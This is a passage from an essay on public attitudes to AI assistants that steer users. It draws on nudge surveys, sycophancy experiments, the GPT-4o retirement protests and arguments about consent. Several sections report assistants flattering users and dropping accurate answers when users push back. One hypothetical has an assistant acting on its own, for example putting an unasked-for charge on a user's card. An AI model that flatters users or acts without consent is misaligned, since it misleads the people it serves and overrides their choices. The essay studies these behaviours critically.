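The best evidence on attitudes to steering comes from surveys about governments. Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser (2019), in *Trusting nudges?*, combined three rounds of surveys covering 20,501 people in 16 countries. Respondents read short descriptions of 15 nudges and said whether they approved or disapproved of each "hypothetical policy". An early round, in September 2015, covered Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the UK:

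| Kind of policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Information that companies must provide, such as calorie labels | 78.0% |
| Government information campaigns | 76.9% |
| Sweet-free checkouts and meat-free days in public canteens | 59.6% |
| Defaults and similar arrangements | 54.8% |
| Subliminal cinema advertising against smoking and overeating | 42.5% |

The average for defaults combines popular and unpopular ones. Majorities in all six countries supported defaults that enrol people in green energy, but rejected one that would charge air passengers for their carbon emissions and one that would give €50 of each taxpayer's money to the Red Cross. The pattern was similar in the United States, where, according to Research Live's *BE bites*, 80% approved of automatic enrolment in retirement savings plans, while 73% disapproved of a default that would donate $50 of a person's tax refund. Both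 of these defaults take money from people who don't opt out, but the retirement plan returns it to them later. People seem much more willing to let someone steer their money towards their own future than towards a good cause.

People who trust public institutions more also tend to approve of nudges more. Sunstein and colleagues estimated that an average person with the lowest possible trust would have about a 55% chance of approving of government encouragement of green energy, compared with almost 95% for someone with the highest. Across all 15 nudges, approval was about 20 percentage points higher at the highest level of trust than at the lowest. They also cite research in which people trusted scientists who proposed nudges more than a government working group that did. The survey measured trust in bodies such as courts and universities, so it can't show how people would react to an AI company.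 But if motive matters as much for AI companies, users will probably be more suspicious of a spending reminder from one that also sells advertising.

Overwhelming majorities in China and South Korea approved of nearly all the nudges, while people in Denmark, Hungary and Japan were more cautious. After adjusting for trust, politics and other characteristics, average approval was about 14 points higher in South Korea than in the US, and about 7 points lower in Denmark. Age made less difference than country. For each additional ten years of age, approval of defaults was about 1.4 points lower, but approval of government campaigns was slightly higher.

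Most of these questions were about policies for everyone, but *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (Gold, Lin and colleagues, 2020) asked people about nudges aimed at themselves, covering diet, exercise, alcohol, smoking and personal finances. On average, people found nearly all of the nudges acceptable and preferred transparent ones. Financial nudges were the least acceptable, and the only nudge people rejected on average was an opaque financial one. Believing that a nudge would work mattered at least as much as transparency, partly because people who expected it to work also wanted to change. An assistant that helps someone save should therefore be especially open about how it does so.

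### From suggestions to actions

*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study of attitudes to AI assistants, with 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted what Mihale-Wilson calls soft paternalism, but consistently resisted fully autonomous action by the assistant. She seems to use the term to mean gentle steering that leaves the action to the user, which differs from Feinberg's sense.

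People resisted assistants acting on their own even in some cases where they didn't think it reduced their autonomy. They may have worried about mistakes or wanted the assistant to ask first. Suppose an assistant books the £60 battery replacement that a user would have chosen anyway. The user has lost no option they wanted, but might still object to finding the charge on their card. A developer can't answer that objection by pointing out that the assistant predicted the user's choice correctly.

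Conversely, people may not object to steering because they haven't noticed it. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* warns that opaque AI can hide restrictions on people's autonomy and so prevent their usual resistance. A lack of complaints about a hidden ranking is therefore weak evidence that users accept it.

Even visible help may be unwelcome if people didn't ask for it. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) distinguishes between an assistant that waits for a request, one that offers to work on a presentation, and one that does the work unprompted. According to its title, unrequested help can backfire. The assistant that offers lets the user refuse before it does anything, which fits the distinction Mihale-Wilson's participants made.

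People can also value an assistant that makes them think, yet be no keener to use it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared an assistant that gave recommendations with one that built on people's own reasoning. More people found the one that built on their reasoning helpful (81% against 71%), and slightly fewer felt that it interfered with their decisions (19% against 24%). But more people said they would use the recommending assistant in real life (86% against 76%). It took less mental effort, but it also gave more people new insights, so they may have preferred it for reasons other than saving effort.

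### What people say and what they choose

Asked what they want from AI, people mention truthfulness more than any other value, according to an international survey that Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite. Naveed and Fain then tested how people respond to an assistant that puts accuracy first. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured how it behaved:

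| Version of the assistant | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when the user pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to be strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of these versions or a mildly sycophantic one, and another 198 to get feedback on two emails. People rated the accurate assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, although it had been instructed to be respectful. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version. The quality of the finished emails did not differ clearly between versions, so people had little visible reason to put up with the criticism on that task.

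The strongly sycophantic version did no better than the ordinary one on these ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found something similar in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much to give away. After a conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and the researchers carried out some of these choices. About 65% wanted the same one. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower when the chatbot was made more sycophantic, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance. People also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable.

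These results fit with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that people preferred a sycophantic model, because the alternatives in that study were a neutral model and a challenging one. Ordinary assistants already agree with users a great deal. People seem to dislike getting less agreement than they are used to, but they don't necessarily want more. A company may therefore lose some approval by making its assistant more candid, but adding flattery may not gain it any.

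Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people will accept being moved away from their first inclination. Their ordinary chatbot flattered people and gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no conversation. They also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer and felt more certain of their choices. The opposing arguments, though fewer, may have mattered most because people had not thought of them. This is encouraging for an assistant that would mention the exam without lecturing, though none of these decisions involved a tired person with work to do.

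Present bias may explain part of the gap between what people say and what they choose. Someone answering a survey about an assistant that insists on study sessions is in the same position as the student on Sunday. They might approve of the assistant in the survey but rate it poorly on the evening of a session. Both answers can be sincere, but a company that relies on the survey will overestimate how welcome the feature is when the assistant is insisting.

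Few smokers in the Philippine trial accepted a deposit account, and optional educational tools often attract few users, which suggests that demand for such help is limited. Some people who decline don't need the help. Others may misjudge their own future behaviour, and a developer can't tell from low take-up which group is larger.

### The loss of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, known for its warmth and agreeableness. After protests, it restored GPT-4o within days, but only paying subscribers got it back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model from the one the user had selected. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

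*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first protest. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some users objected mainly to losing the choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who claims to know what a child wants. Of the 31 posts that described the change in strongly coercive terms, such as "forced", 52% also appealed to users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The group is small, but the difference suggests that people were angry about how the change was made as well as about the new model's personality.

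In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the movement for eight months and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% mentioned users' rights. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes Japanese and English speakers who compared the loss to losing a friend or companion.

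Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. This doesn't show that few people switched to another assistant, because those who did had little reason to keep posting under a hashtag about saving GPT-4o. The posts also came from people who cared enough to protest. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's final retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But most users could no longer choose it, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would be 900,000 people.

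GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides being less flattering, so the case is weak evidence about whether people accept a less flattering assistant. It does show that a vocal minority can change a product. OpenAI said the feedback had led it to improve later models' personality and let users adjust how warm the models are, and it promised to reduce "preachy" responses. A company that wants to reduce emotional reliance on its assistant has to expect resistance from the people who rely on it most. It could reduce some of that resistance by giving them notice, explaining its reasons and letting them choose when to switch models.

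### From approval to legitimacy

A developer might use the surveys to defend steering as follows:

1. Most people approve of steering users towards goals such as saving or better health.
2. A practice that most people approve of is legitimate.
3. An assistant may therefore steer this user towards those goals.

Sunstein and colleagues make a weaker claim, that survey answers deserve respectful attention but "should not be decisive". A better version of the argument appeals to what people want for themselves. Many people agree they have self-control problems, as Sunstein (2024) points out, so steering could make them better off by their own judgment. Sugden questions the related claim that people want to be nudged. Someone can admit to eating too much cake and still prefer to deal with it alone, much as someone can admit to being untidy without wanting a stranger to clean their bedroom.

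Majority approval of a policy doesn't mean that everyone it affects has consented. If 80% of a million users approve of a spending block, switching it on for everyone imposes it on 200,000 people who don't approve. Even those who do may have agreed only to the general idea, not to being stopped from buying a train ticket to see a sick parent.

People may also approve of steering mainly when it is aimed at others. Suppose researchers ask 800 non-smokers and 200 smokers about an assistant that discourages people from ordering cigarettes. If 90% of the non-smokers and 40% of the smokers approve, overall approval is 80%, although most of the people the assistant would steer do not approve. These figures are invented, but Sunstein and colleagues did find that smokers were less favourable to anti-smoking campaigns, and that people who often ate meat were less favourable to meat-free days. Gold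 and colleagues found that people sometimes welcome nudges for themselves too, so researchers should survey the people affected and report their answers separately.

Users rate some disempowering conversations more highly, which suggests that they may like an assistant that weakens them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic model found its conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to act on its advice than those who used the neutral one, but they ended up less satisfied with their social lives. Users' approval of an assistant is poor evidence of its effects when they can't see those effects.

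Disapproval doesn't prove that an assistant did anything wrong either. Naveed and Fain's accurate assistant annoyed people partly by disagreeing with them, and users have no right to have an assistant agree with a false claim. But if most people object to an assistant acting on its own, developers should not make it do so by default, because they can't assume that a user who hasn't stated a preference wants this.

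### Letting each user opt in

One reply is to make steering optional. A user who switches on a spending block has consented to it, so the developer no longer needs to infer consent from what other people say. The Decision Lab's *Giving People The Tools To Nudge Themselves* describes a similar idea, in which people learn how their surroundings affect their behaviour and then arrange their own nudges. Someone saving for a flat could ask the assistant to mention the deposit before any purchase over £100, and would know why the reminder appeared.

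This answers the objections about majorities and about steering other people. It works less well if the user's only choice is a box ticked during setup, or if the company later changes what the setting does. The GPT-4o users who selected one model and got another had reason to doubt what their selection meant. Consent to a reminder also doesn't cover a refusal, which needs the same explicit agreement as any other binding commitment.

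Users can opt in to flattery, so opting in doesn't solve the problem of users who like what weakens them. If someone knowingly chooses a warm, encouraging assistant, that is their decision, and warmth may be what they need. Unjustified praise is harder to consent to, because it works best on people who believe it. An assistant could tell users that in this mode it will praise their work regardless of its quality, but few people would then enjoy the praise much.

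A developer can reach naive users by offering the setting when the need is visible, such as after a user says they regret a purchase, and letting them try it for a month. At the end of the month, the assistant should show the user what the setting did, including any purchases it delayed that they still wanted, and switch it off unless they choose to keep it.
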